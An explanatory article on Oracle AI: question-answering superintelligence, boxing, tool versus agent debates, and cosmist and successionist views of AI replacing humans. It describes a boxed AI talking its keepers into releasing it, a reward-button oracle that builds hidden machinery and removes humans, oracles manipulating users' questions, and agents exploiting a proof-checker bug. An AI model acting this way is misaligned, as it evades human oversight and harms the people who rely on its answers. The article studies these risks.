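# Oracle AI: a superintelligence that only answers questions, and the dispute over whether to give it free rein

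## What an Oracle AI is

An Oracle AI, or oracle, is a proposed superintelligent computer system that affects the world only by answering questions. People type in questions and decide what to do with the answers. Researchers have discussed such designs for decades as a way to learn from a machine far cleverer than any human without giving it control of robots, money or anything else. They disagree about whether the restriction would keep people safe, and some people object to restricting such a mind at all.

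### The basic terms

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain. A system that outclassed the best chemists, lawyers, generals and novelists at their own work would qualify. A chess program that beats every human does not, because it can do nothing else.

An agent is a system that selects its outputs for the effects they will have on the world. A program that chooses share trades to raise a portfolio's value is an agent.

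Theorists often describe an agent's aims with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent ranks higher. The agent scores each available action *a* by its expected utility,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(*o*) is that outcome's number. It then takes the action with the highest score. If the trading program's utility is simply dollars gained, it will pass up a certain $100 for an even chance of $300 or nothing, because the gamble scores 150. Anything the function leaves out has no weight. A trader whose utility counts only dollars has no reason to avoid ruining a pension fund on the way.

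Many researchers expect trouble from such agents because of two claims that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in his paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). One, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, where "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence could, for example, have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. The thesis concerns which minds are possible and does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they intended.

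Instrumental convergence is the claim that most final goals give an agent reason to seek resources and avoid being shut down. The sand-counter does not value its own existence, but it cannot count once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from reaching the switch. Bostrom adds that an agent has a similar reason to keep its goals from being changed, because a future version with different goals would not work towards the present ones.

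Together, the two claims mean that greater intelligence does not necessarily bring better goals, and that a very capable agent with the wrong goals could come into conflict with people over ordinary things like electricity and the off switch. One response is to give the agent the right goals, but the oracle proposal relies mostly on limiting what the agent can do.

### One request, four kinds of system

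Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AI systems into four "castes": oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. Katja Grace's reading group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), summarises how they differ. The differences are easiest to see if a hospital asks each of them for the same thing, such as a cure for motor neurone disease.

The oracle sends back text giving the structure of a compound, the steps for making it, a dose and the reasons for expecting it to work. Nothing more happens until someone at the hospital reads the answer, checks it and acts on it. Such systems already exist in narrow fields. Bostrom's example is the pocket calculator, a superhuman oracle for arithmetic.

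A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. If told to cure a disease, it would make the drug, arrange the trials, ship the doses and stop. Bostrom would prefer a genie that worked out what its users intended, since one that took the command literally could eliminate the disease by killing everyone who has it.

A sovereign acts in the world on its own initiative in pursuit of long-term goals, so the hospital's request hardly matters. If its goals include human health, it may have started on the disease before the hospital asked, and it will go on afterwards to whatever it ranks next. If they do not, the request may change nothing. Grace points out that the term also covers modest systems, such as an AI with an office job or an artificial equivalent of the reader.

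The tool is harder to classify. Bostrom defines it as "a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", as quoted by a commenter in the discussion under *Superintelligence 16*, the next instalment of the reading group. The hospital's chemists would run it as they run any search program, entering the properties they need and getting back a ranked list of molecules. From the outside this looks just like the oracle, but "oracle" describes what a system may do to the world, while "tool" describes how it works inside. An oracle might therefore be a tool or a full agent whose only available action is to answer. Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether a very powerful question-answerer could be free of goals in a 2012 exchange about "tool AI".

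The other castes overlap too. A genie with a broad enough command ("end all disease") could work for decades without further instructions and become hard to distinguish from a sovereign. A genie might also describe what it is about to do and wait for approval, which makes it somewhat more like an oracle. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classifies oracles as a subtype of genie built only to answer questions.

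Bostrom also argues that each caste could more or less do the work of the others. An oracle can write the blueprint for a genie, and a genie can follow an order to do nothing except answer questions. The castes are therefore different ways to control a system of roughly the same ultimate power. A genie looks more dangerous than an oracle, because anyone willing to confine a genie securely could ask it for blueprints instead and avoid the risk of its actions. But the full ranking by safety is less obvious, because even an oracle that works perfectly will serve whoever operates it. A sovereign with good goals would not depend on one person's character in that way, though a sovereign with bad goals would leave people much less chance to intervene.

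### From the sealed box to the oracle

The idea of an oracle AI predates the name. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was already picturing a machine that people consult. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted the remark and described a more careful version from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for work on nanotechnology. Drexler suggested surrounding the machine with rules or physical barriers and examining its results so that people could use them safely.

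Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought physical confinement could not work. He imagined a person confined to a house, with only a thin data link to masters outside who thought a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters would be nearly two years for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that, over a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge assumed that the prisoner wants to escape, and much of the later argument is about whether an oracle would want to.

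On mailing lists in the early 2000s, people usually called this idea "AI in a box". *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes a typical exchange in which one person suggests sealed hardware with a single communication channel to the programmers, and another replies that a mind smarter than any human would talk the programmers into letting it out. Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, offered to settle such arguments by playing the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours. He would pay ten dollars to any gatekeeper who didn't let him out.

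An oracle is an AI whose role is to answer questions, and a box is a set of barriers that contain an AI, though people often use "oracle" and "boxed AI" to mean the same thing. Developers could leave an oracle unboxed if they trusted its goals, or box an AI that does something other than answer questions. The Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* entry lists building an oracle as one of several containment methods.

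LessWrong's *Oracle AI* entry credits the name to Bostrom. The word was in use by December 2005, when Michael Wilson wrote on the SL4 mailing list that an oracle was Bostrom's preferred option. Bostrom replied in *Re: Passive AI* (2005) that "preferred" might be too strong. The main rival at the time was Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that would remake the world according to humanity's "extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Bostrom thought an oracle's goal looked easier to specify than that. His example was to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using given circuits and sources of information, and print it on ten pages.

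By 2008, Oracle AI had been proposed often enough to annoy some people. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) treated it as an idea that newcomers keep reinventing, but he admitted in a comment that, out of respect for Bostrom, he reconsidered about once a year how much safety it would add. A journal article followed in 2012, then Bostrom's book in 2014. Work in 2025 and 2026 on Scientist AI, a predictor trained to have no preference among outcomes, continues this line of research. The word "oracle" also has an older, separate meaning in computability theory, where it refers to an imaginary device that solves a given class of problem in one step.

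### The 2012 paper

*Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines*, and Grace calls it the main paper on the topic. The three write that making a superintelligence's goals safe in general has turned out to be considerably harder than expected. They therefore consider a narrower case, an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", and discuss ways of controlling it.

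*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion paper from the same research group, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, does not estimate how likely superintelligence is. It assumes only that nobody has shown it to be impossible. It also assumes no particular architecture, so some of the precautions it discusses may not fit the system people eventually build. In the paper, the oracle sits in a box, has no physical manipulators and communicates by text. Because it is software, its keepers can copy it or reset it after every question. Its goals may be hostile or just wrong, and its keepers should assume that it is considerably more intelligent than they are, which rules out simple tricks.

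Under those assumptions, the precautions fall into three groups. Capability control limits what the system can reach or how much it can say, for instance by allowing only the replies "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Checks and balances aim to catch bad behaviour early. The keepers might ask only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time, then verify a random sample chosen after the answers are in. Motivational control works on the system's goals. According to the companion paper, it has the most room for improvement, since engineers already understand walls and locks fairly well.

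*Thinking inside the box* also divides questions into predictions ("what would happen if…?") and problems ("how can we achieve…?"). The hospital would be asking for a prediction with "What would happen if we gave this compound to a thousand patients?", because the doctors supply the plan and the oracle only describes its consequences. If the hospital instead asks "How can we cure the disease?", it poses a problem, and the oracle chooses the plan from a range of possibilities no human could survey. The oracle's choice then also determines whether the plan has any side effects that the doctors forgot to rule out.

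Wilson had made much the same point in 2005, in the message Bostrom was replying to. He argued that asking an oracle for a plan of action allows it to reshape the world through you, as far as you are willing to follow the plan. Limiting the oracle to predictions reduces this influence, but people then have to think up candidate cures themselves and submit them one at a time. They lose much of the benefit of consulting a superintelligence, which might think of a cure nobody else would.

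Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous". The companion paper calls oracles "strictly safer". This stronger claim holds if everything else stays the same, because restricting an AI to sending text removes some of its ways of causing harm and adds none. But people may well trust an oracle more, and watch it less, than they would an AI that can act directly. In either case, the remaining danger comes through the people who read its answers. A clever enough oracle could persuade or trick them, or they could come to depend on it too heavily to turn it off.

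### Why the idea appeals to people

Much of what people hope to get from a superintelligence is information. Once someone knows which molecule cures a disease, ordinary laboratories can make it and regulators can test it. The same goes for a mathematical proof or a better battery. An oracle would be of little direct use for work that consists of acting, such as nursing or driving. Still, the discoveries are what people cannot supply themselves, and an oracle would provide them while leaving every decision to act to humans.

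Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised this intuition with Jaan Tallinn, an investor and donor to AI-risk research, in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published. Karnofsky argued that if a computer can work out what the world would look like after each possible action, its designers can have it report the results and do nothing else. Tallinn answered that the computation itself must be safe and must not, for example, turn the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or check an answer. This is instrumental convergence applied to an oracle, because more hardware nearly always helps if the goal is the most accurate answer possible. Bostrom's five-second limit and fixed list of circuits are meant to prevent this. Bostrom regarded such disasters as "rather crude failure modes" and thought an oracle would be useful only if safe rules against them could be found.

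An oracle could also be a first step toward more ambitious AI. Its users could ask how to build that AI safely, or what would happen if they tried, before launching anything they could not recall. Bostrom conceded that this would make the askers very powerful and that somebody would have to limit who could ask, since a terrorist could ask questions too. The reply was that an unwise group with access to such technology would otherwise build an unsafe world-changing AI directly, and that it may be easier to persuade people to ask a few sensible questions first than to build a benevolent sovereign.

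*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also argues that libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each want a sovereign that acts on their own values. They could all agree, though, to define a safe oracle as one that stays in its box and answers accurately. The oracle's designers would avoid most of the enormous detail needed to write down a whole system of human values.

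The argument is persuasive for questions of fact, such as whether a compound binds to a protein. It is weaker for questions like "what is the best way to end poverty?", where an accurate answer depends on what counts as best. In Yudkowsky's extreme example, an oracle that could correctly provide the code of an AI that always does the right thing would need to know what the right thing is, so its builders would not have avoided any of the work of specifying it.

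### Two separate disputes

Nearly everything above assumes that people are entitled to limit a superintelligence for their own protection, which is a value judgment. Human supremacists (a neutral label here) think people should constrain an AI's motives so that human interests prevail. Cosmists think it matters more to build minds greater than ours and let them pursue their own goals than to keep humans in charge. To a cosmist, an oracle that worked perfectly could be the worst outcome, because a great mind would spend its existence answering other people's questions.

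The other dispute is about whether a system that only answers questions would in fact be safe, and whether it would stay that way once people had reasons to give it more to do. Someone can be on the human side and still think an oracle would persuade its keepers to release it within a week. A cosmist can accept that confinement would work and object to it because it would work. Experiments on persuasion cannot establish who ought to be in charge, and a proof that humans deserve to be would not change how secure a text channel is.

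## Whether answering questions makes a system an agent

The factual dispute begins with whether an oracle is an agent. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) defines an oracle as a forecaster that "does not autonomously pursue goals", which means it is not an agent. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe a question-answering machine in a world that persists as an agent whose actions are pieces of text. The two descriptions can be true of different machines, and much of the danger depends on how a machine chooses its answers.

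### Three systems with the same forecast

Suppose three systems each report a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow.

An ordinary weather model takes measurements of pressure, wind and temperature, then uses the equations of the atmosphere to simulate the next day fifty times from slightly different starting points. If rain falls in 35 of the runs, it prints a 70 per cent chance of rain. It never compares possible forecasts with one another, so the consequences of a forecast cannot affect which one it prints. A system like this is a predictor, which estimates how probable statements are regardless of what effects its estimates have. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the laws of physics, which can be used to predict what will happen but contain no preference about it.

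Another system picks whichever forecast it expects to score best. Its score might be a penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. If the system's own estimate is 70 per cent, a forecast of 70 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while forecasts of 50 and 90 per cent each have an expected penalty of 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule like this "proper" because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real estimate. The system therefore also prints 70 per cent, as long as its forecast cannot change the weather and it has no other way to get a good score.

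The last system belongs to an umbrella shop and chooses the forecasts that will sell the most umbrellas over the year. People would stop trusting it if it predicted rain every day, so on most days it gives its real estimate, and it exaggerates the chance of rain only when that will increase the year's sales. It is an agent, but someone who checked a month of its forecasts against the weather might find nothing wrong.

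The score-maximiser is the hardest of these to classify, because it becomes an agent if the score is an event in the world. Daniel Dewey, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, described such a case to the journalist Ross Andersen for a 2013 essay in the magazine *Aeon*. Engineers build an oracle that learns from reward, and they press a button on its side whenever it gets an engineering problem right. The oracle's goal is to receive as many button presses as possible over the entire future. Its builders expect it to do this by solving problems, and at first it does. It even adds safety features nobody asked for, so that people use it more and tell it more about the world. But correct answers are only one way to get the button pressed. The oracle eventually supplies a supposed cure for a disease, which is really a tiny factory under its control. It builds machines that press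 the button as fast as possible, then deals with whatever might interrupt them, including humans, without needing to dislike anyone.

AI systems have already found ways to score well without giving the right answer. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference, with an automated checker judging the proofs. When the conjectures became too difficult, one agent found a bug that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some of the other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. These systems were agents from the start, so the study does not show how an oracle would behave. But they scored well without solving the original problems, even though few questions have clearer right answers than whether a proof works.

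### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky's case for "tool AI" is, in effect, that engineers can build something like the weather model at any level of intelligence. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in May 2012, he explained why GiveWell would not recommend donations to Yudkowsky's organisation. He objected, among other things, that the institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent.

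Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps. It scores several routes by things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky admitted that one could fit a utility function to the program's behaviour, as one could to any behaviour, but the program doesn't choose its actions to maximise one, so nothing would lead it to deceive anybody.

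Karnofsky wrote out the difference between an agent and a tool as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given existing data D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way and which other actions score well. Karnofsky thought it a category error to describe a tool as wanting something. The oracles other authors discussed seemed different, because they were either hostile agents locked in a box or agents with a carefully designed wish to be helpful.

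Some people had already objected in conversation that a tool might need more data, and that collecting it is a potentially dangerous action. Karnofsky answered that the tool treats its existing data as fixed, apart perhaps from a few safe look-ups. If more data would help, the tool can report this and let people decide whether to collect it. Others expected advanced AI to come from a program rewriting its own code, and thought this would inevitably produce an agent. Karnofsky replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and become a better tool.

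In his reply later that year, Yudkowsky examined a sketch of the Google Maps AI that Karnofsky had given Tallinn. The sketch was a few lines of code that built a utility function from the user's request, went through all possible actions, predicted the outcome of each, and reported the best one. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had explained how to build a system that could understand what the user wants, model the world, find good plans without checking every possibility, and explain the best plan to the user.

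The difficulty lies in explaining the answer. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the recommendation rests on a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a planning system recommends a DNA sequence that will make a cancer-curing protein, people cannot check how the protein will fold. Users will get tired of taking such answers on faith and ask for plans they can understand, and the system must then choose between possible explanations. Yudkowsky suggested that the rule for choosing, put into English from mathematics, might be to bring the user's beliefs about relevant consequences closer to reality. Such a rule gives the system a goal about the user's state of mind, so the step in which the tool merely "summarises" becomes a search for the text with the best effect on its reader.

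Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally takes the form of a tool. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without needing the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that wait for human approval because those are the ones they deal with.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky went on to discuss AIXI in the comments. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which no real computer could run. Karnofsky proposed a way to turn an approximation of it into a tool. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, using programs that may represent the world in terms no human would recognise, so there would be nothing readable to summarise. Karnofsky answered that ordinary software often has this problem and people still design good interfaces for it. Yudkowsky pointed to the winner of the Netflix Prize for predicting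 film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms, and argued that its predictions would be far harder to explain than those of Google Maps.

Later developments favour Yudkowsky on one point. Karnofsky limited his argument to AI in which programmers can separate the calculation from the action, and this may not be possible in a neural network. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chess network that proposes a move instantly. Its planning is implicit in what it has learned, so it has no list of scored alternatives to display. Still, a program that shows people a route has fewer ways to hurt them than one that drives the car. One commenter under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* argued that a faulty tool would go wrong in much the same way as a faulty agent, but even he or she did not completely deny a difference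 in safety.

### What counts as an accurate answer

The proposal to define a safe oracle as one that stays in its box and answers accurately doesn't specify which accurate answer the oracle should give. Suppose someone asks who will win an election. "One of the candidates" is almost certain to be true and tells the person nothing, yet a rule that rewards only truth would score it above any name. If the rule also rewarded detail, the oracle might correctly list how many ballots in each district will have smudged ink. The person probably wants a name, a rough margin and a mention of the lawsuit that could overturn the result. To pick those facts out of all the true ones, the oracle needs some idea of what people care about.

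Yudkowsky borrowed a grimmer example from a commenter. A patient asks the oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. It replies that there is none, that the patient will soon die, and that this report is 99.999 per cent reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the prediction was correct. The answer is acceptable if the oracle is judged on accuracy, but judging it by how well things turn out for the patient gives it a reason to say false things whenever they would help.

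Warnings pose a further difficulty. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that will prove false because somebody acted on them. An oracle designed to give the answer most likely to come true has an incentive to withhold such warnings. Its designers cannot solve this by ensuring that answers have no influence, because, as *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) observes, people consult an oracle to be informed, "and therefore moved", by its answer.

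Narrowing the questions can reduce these problems. People submit a definite statement, such as "this candidate will take office in January", and the system returns only a probability. The evidence and starting assumptions determine one correct number, and the system has no choice of phrasing. Bengio and colleagues rely on this in their 2025 design. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call a system honest if its data, starting assumptions and type of model determine its answers, and the effects of those answers play no part. An honest system in this sense can still be wrong if its data are poor.

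Limiting the system to narrow questions does not settle how it learns what is true. Developers train current general-purpose models partly to give answers that human graders like. If this training succeeds, the model will repeat the graders' mistakes on questions they get wrong.

### Three components of agency

LawZero, the research organisation where Yoshua Bengio and others are developing the Scientist AI, breaks agency down into affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Fornasiere and colleagues give the examples of a scale, which can only display weights, and a language model with internet access, which can send emails and execute code. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others. Each is a matter of degree, and a system is more agentic the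 more it has of all three.

An oracle is highly intelligent by definition, but it has few affordances, or ways to act on the world. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a person with locked-in syndrome as having none, however intelligent that person is. A computer in a sealed environment does have some, because it can act through the operators who read its output.

The paper defines a system as goal-directed if it breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained by log likelihood is not goal-directed. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever turned out to be true, which is another proper scoring rule, so its best policy is to report its real estimate. But if the designers of a medical scanner make cases with a tumour count double,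 a scanner that estimates a 50 per cent chance of a tumour does best by reporting 67 per cent. Bengio and colleagues count this sort of weighting as a preference.

That is a stricter standard than most people would apply. The scanner leans towards one answer, but this gives it no incentive to cause tumours. The test identifies where a preference can enter, in this case the designers' choice about scoring. Language models are harder to classify. One that has only learned to predict human text has no goals of its own as a predictor, according to Fornasiere and colleagues, but further training on human feedback can easily give it some. Even without that training, a prompt that sets up a goal can make it behave like an agent, because it imitates humans, who are agents.

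LawZero's researchers have become more cautious about how much it helps to remove one of the three components. In 2025 they claimed that removing any one would be enough to mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk. By March 2026 they claimed that this "substantially reduces the associated risks". Their own design tries to eliminate goals and also keeps affordances few, in case either measure fails. The older idea of boxing an oracle relies mainly on limiting affordances, which is a weak safeguard by itself because an oracle can still affect the world through people who act on its answers.

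### From a useful oracle to an agent

Some people doubt that a useful oracle could stay free of goals. Their argument has three premises:

1. Good answers to hard questions require planning about what to compute.
2. Planning requires goals.
3. A goal of being accurate favours getting more resources and easier questions.

If all three hold, a useful oracle will be an agent, with the familiar reasons to gather hardware and resist being shut down.

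Yudkowsky's discussion of the Rubik's Cube supports the first premise. Mathematicians took about fifteen years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and about fifteen more to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They had to decide which mathematics to try and then invent new algorithms. A trained network can answer in a single pass, with no visible planning, but Bengio and colleagues concede that such answers are often incoherent and prone to bias. They would add a slower stage in which the system works through explanations and proofs. The premise seems right for the questions that would make a superintelligence worth consulting.

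The second premise is true only in a weak sense. A program that searches for a proof needs some measure of progress, and finding a proof is a kind of goal. But that goal concerns symbols, and the program can only choose among further computations. Genewein and colleagues describe prediction as a search through hypotheses and planning as a search through policies, or ways of acting. Of these two searches, only planning ranks ways to change the world.

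This distinction is harder to maintain when the system's model of the world includes the computer it runs on. Trying another algorithm and obtaining a faster processor are then both ways to finish the proof. Asking for plans brings a similar risk. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that a system without a reward could still behave much like a reward-maximiser if people ask it for action plans and it produces those most likely to succeed.

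The argument that a question-answering system is an agent is strongest when the system has a goal about its own accuracy. Genewein and colleagues consider an oracle whose only goal is to minimise its future prediction error. It has an implicit incentive to control events to make its predictions more accurate, and to manipulate users into asking questions with more predictable answers. Bengio and colleagues likewise note that making the world more predictable might be a good strategy for maximising long-term accuracy.

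Both warnings concern an oracle whose goal extends beyond the present question. Write S₁ for the score on today's question, S₂ for the score on the next, and so on. An oracle that takes one question at a time picks the answer *a* that maximises E[S₁ | *a*], its expected score today. An oracle that aims for the best overall record picks the answer that maximises

E[S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + … | *a*].

When an oracle's score is summed over many questions, today's answer can raise the total by changing what users ask later. For example, an oracle might average 0.95 on chemistry questions and 0.60 on politics questions, which gives an overall average of 0.775 if users ask about each equally often. If a discouraging answer about politics today led users to ask about chemistry nine times out of ten, the average would rise to 0.915. The oracle would gain 140 points over the next thousand questions and lose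 at most one point by answering today's question badly.

An oracle whose utility function covers only the current question has no motive to influence later ones, as a commenter under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* pointed out. Another commenter replied that many copies of the oracle might still coordinate to make each other's predictions more accurate. Genewein and colleagues think that short-sighted systems could avoid the usual pressure to acquire resources and preserve themselves "at least to some degree". But a short-sighted oracle still has a reason to seek more hardware, unless something like Bostrom's limits on time and circuits applies to each answer.

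A more basic reply is that an oracle can be accurate without having accuracy as a goal. A thermometer is accurate, but it does nothing to keep the room at a temperature it can easily measure. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues address the worry that any sufficiently capable system with a persistent goal will seek resources and self-preservation, even if the goal is only to predict well. They propose a training process that rewards the system for fitting data already collected and never for the effects of its answers. If that works, the third premise does not apply, because the system has no goal that extra resources would serve.

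The argument therefore shows how developers could turn an oracle into an agent by accident, though not that every useful oracle must be an agent. Developers might improve their product in an ordinary way, by selecting whichever version has the best record with its users over a year. This would favour any version that nudged people towards questions it could answer.

Developers might not notice if an oracle began to act as an agent. Bengio and colleagues suggest that intention shows up statistically, when a system reliably produces an outcome that it would almost never reach without aiming for it. One warning sign in an oracle might be that its users' questions drift steadily towards the subjects it answers best. But people also learn what an oracle is good at and ask it more about that, so the questions could drift without the oracle intending it.

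## The human-supremacist and cosmist positions

People who want an oracle without goals of its own usually assume that humans should stay in charge of their machines. Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist, expected human control to become the great political question of the century, and thought billions of people would die in a war over it. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2008) called the two main sides Cosmists, who want to build "artilects" (artificial intellects), and Terrans, who want to stop them. Artilects would be godlike machines with mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level.

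### De Garis's three camps

The estimate of what artilects could do compares raw processing speeds. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections that signal at most ten times a second, for a total of at most about 10¹⁶ signals a second. A handheld computer that stored one bit on each atom and switched it in a quadrillionth of a second could perform about 10⁴⁰ switches a second, and one the size of an asteroid about 10⁵². De Garis expected storage on single atoms by about 2020, but no such computer exists. He also granted that speed alone is not intelligence. The question of who should be in charge doesn't depend on these figures, because it would also arise with a machine that was only somewhat better than people at everything.

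De Garis gives the Cosmists six arguments, three of which are about why artilects are worth building. Humans live for about 80 years in a universe that is billions of years old and has a trillion trillion stars, and their concerns look pathetic by comparison. Artilects could understand that universe, travel through it and reshape it. Cosmism would also serve as a religion for scientists who no longer believe in one, and its followers would feel that they were making gods. The other three arguments are predictions that people won't stop because they are curious by nature, that the artificial-brain industry will become too large to halt, and that the Chinese and American militaries will not let each other get ahead.

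The Terrans' main argument is that artilects might come to see humans as pests and could easily exterminate them. Engineers would probably produce artilects by a process like evolution, so nobody could predict their behavior. Terrans also recoil from the thought of their own children turning into something alien, and they call the Cosmists selfish for gambling with other people's lives as well as their own. Because finished artilects would win any fight, the Terrans would have to strike before anyone built them. They would rather kill a few million Cosmists than lose billions of humans.

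Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains. Some hope that if everybody did this, there would be nothing left to fight about. De Garis thought the Terrans would treat Cyborgs as Cosmists, because a brain with enough added hardware is hardly different from an artilect.

De Garis estimated the death toll by extending a curve through the Napoleonic Wars, with a million deaths, and the two world wars, with about 20 million and 50 to 100 million. Three data points are a weak basis for a forecast. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew de Garis a little, wrote in the profile *Hugo de Garis* that another world war would more likely be about religion, money or national pride. Goertzel was also struck by a contradiction. De Garis told the press that brain-building might destroy the world and said, "I feel I am part of the problem," but he had also designed a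 computer for evolving artificial brains and hoped to use it to run a robot kitten with a billion artificial neurons.

At the end of his talks, de Garis usually asked the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might decide to wipe it out. The vote generally fell between 60/40 and 40/60. He thought most people were torn, as he was. These were informal votes among people who had just heard him speak, so they are poor evidence of public opinion. The question also left out the option of building such minds and making them serve people, which now matters a great deal.

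### What each side holds

Human supremacists hold that people should constrain an AI's motives so that human interests prevail. Their position is less strict than that of the Terrans, who oppose building a superintelligence at all. Human supremacists would allow one if its builders can constrain what it wants. The builders could do this by giving it goals that serve people or, as with some designs for an oracle, by giving it no goals for the world. A human supremacist might think that animals and even machines have interests, and still want humans to have the final decision.

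Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, is an example of the human-supremacist position. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he writes that "humans matter more than tech or AI", and he thinks superintelligence can surpass every earlier invention only by respecting that principle. He wants superintelligence to be contained and always focused on human well-being.

Few people would call themselves human supremacists. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the term for someone who thinks only humans should exist until the universe ends, a view they reject in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The position defined above is much milder, and nothing in Suleyman's article suggests that he would object to intelligent aliens.

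Cosmists value greater minds with their own goals more than they value human control. They don't necessarily want anyone to die, but they must accept that a superintelligence with free rein might do things humans would have forbidden, because one that could do only what humans allowed would not have free rein.

Globaia's chronology of ideas about the future uses "Cosmism" in a wider sense, applying it to Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), which looks forward to people merging with technology, uploading their minds and spreading to the stars. Someone who wants all of that but also wants humans to decide how it happens would be both a cosmist in Goertzel's sense and a human supremacist in the sense used here.

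### Successionism today

Today's cosmists are more often called AI successionists, because they think AI should inherit the world from humanity. *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel's report for Vox, describes an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised it to discuss the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could be "just a tool for us". Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

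Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though Samuel could name only the keynote speakers. Their presence doesn't show that they agreed, since Carson was there too. But a researcher from one of the major AI companies said over drinks afterwards that it would be all right if humans did not survive, because AIs have learned from human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

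Faggella's view is more conditional than this. He defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly let it, and not humanity, decide the future of life, according to a June 2025 *Wired* report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) counts him among the more nuanced successionists, who oppose human torment and destruction but are open to digital species replacing humanity as we know it. It contrasts them with groups like Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that would worship an AI godhead. A mindless factory would fail Faggella's test. He therefore needs a way to identify a worthy machine before it takes over, even though a power-seeking machine would have good reason to appear worthy.

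The best-known scientist on this side is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the method of training AI by reward. *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* (Landymore, 2025) describes a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price, who calls such people "cheerful apocalyptics". Sutton told Price that there is nothing sacred about humans, and that if they really were keeping the universe from being the best it could be, their passing would be OK. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a critic of Silicon Valley, said that few people hold this belief but that they occupy positions of great influence. This is one insider's impression, though it is consistent with the guest list in New York.

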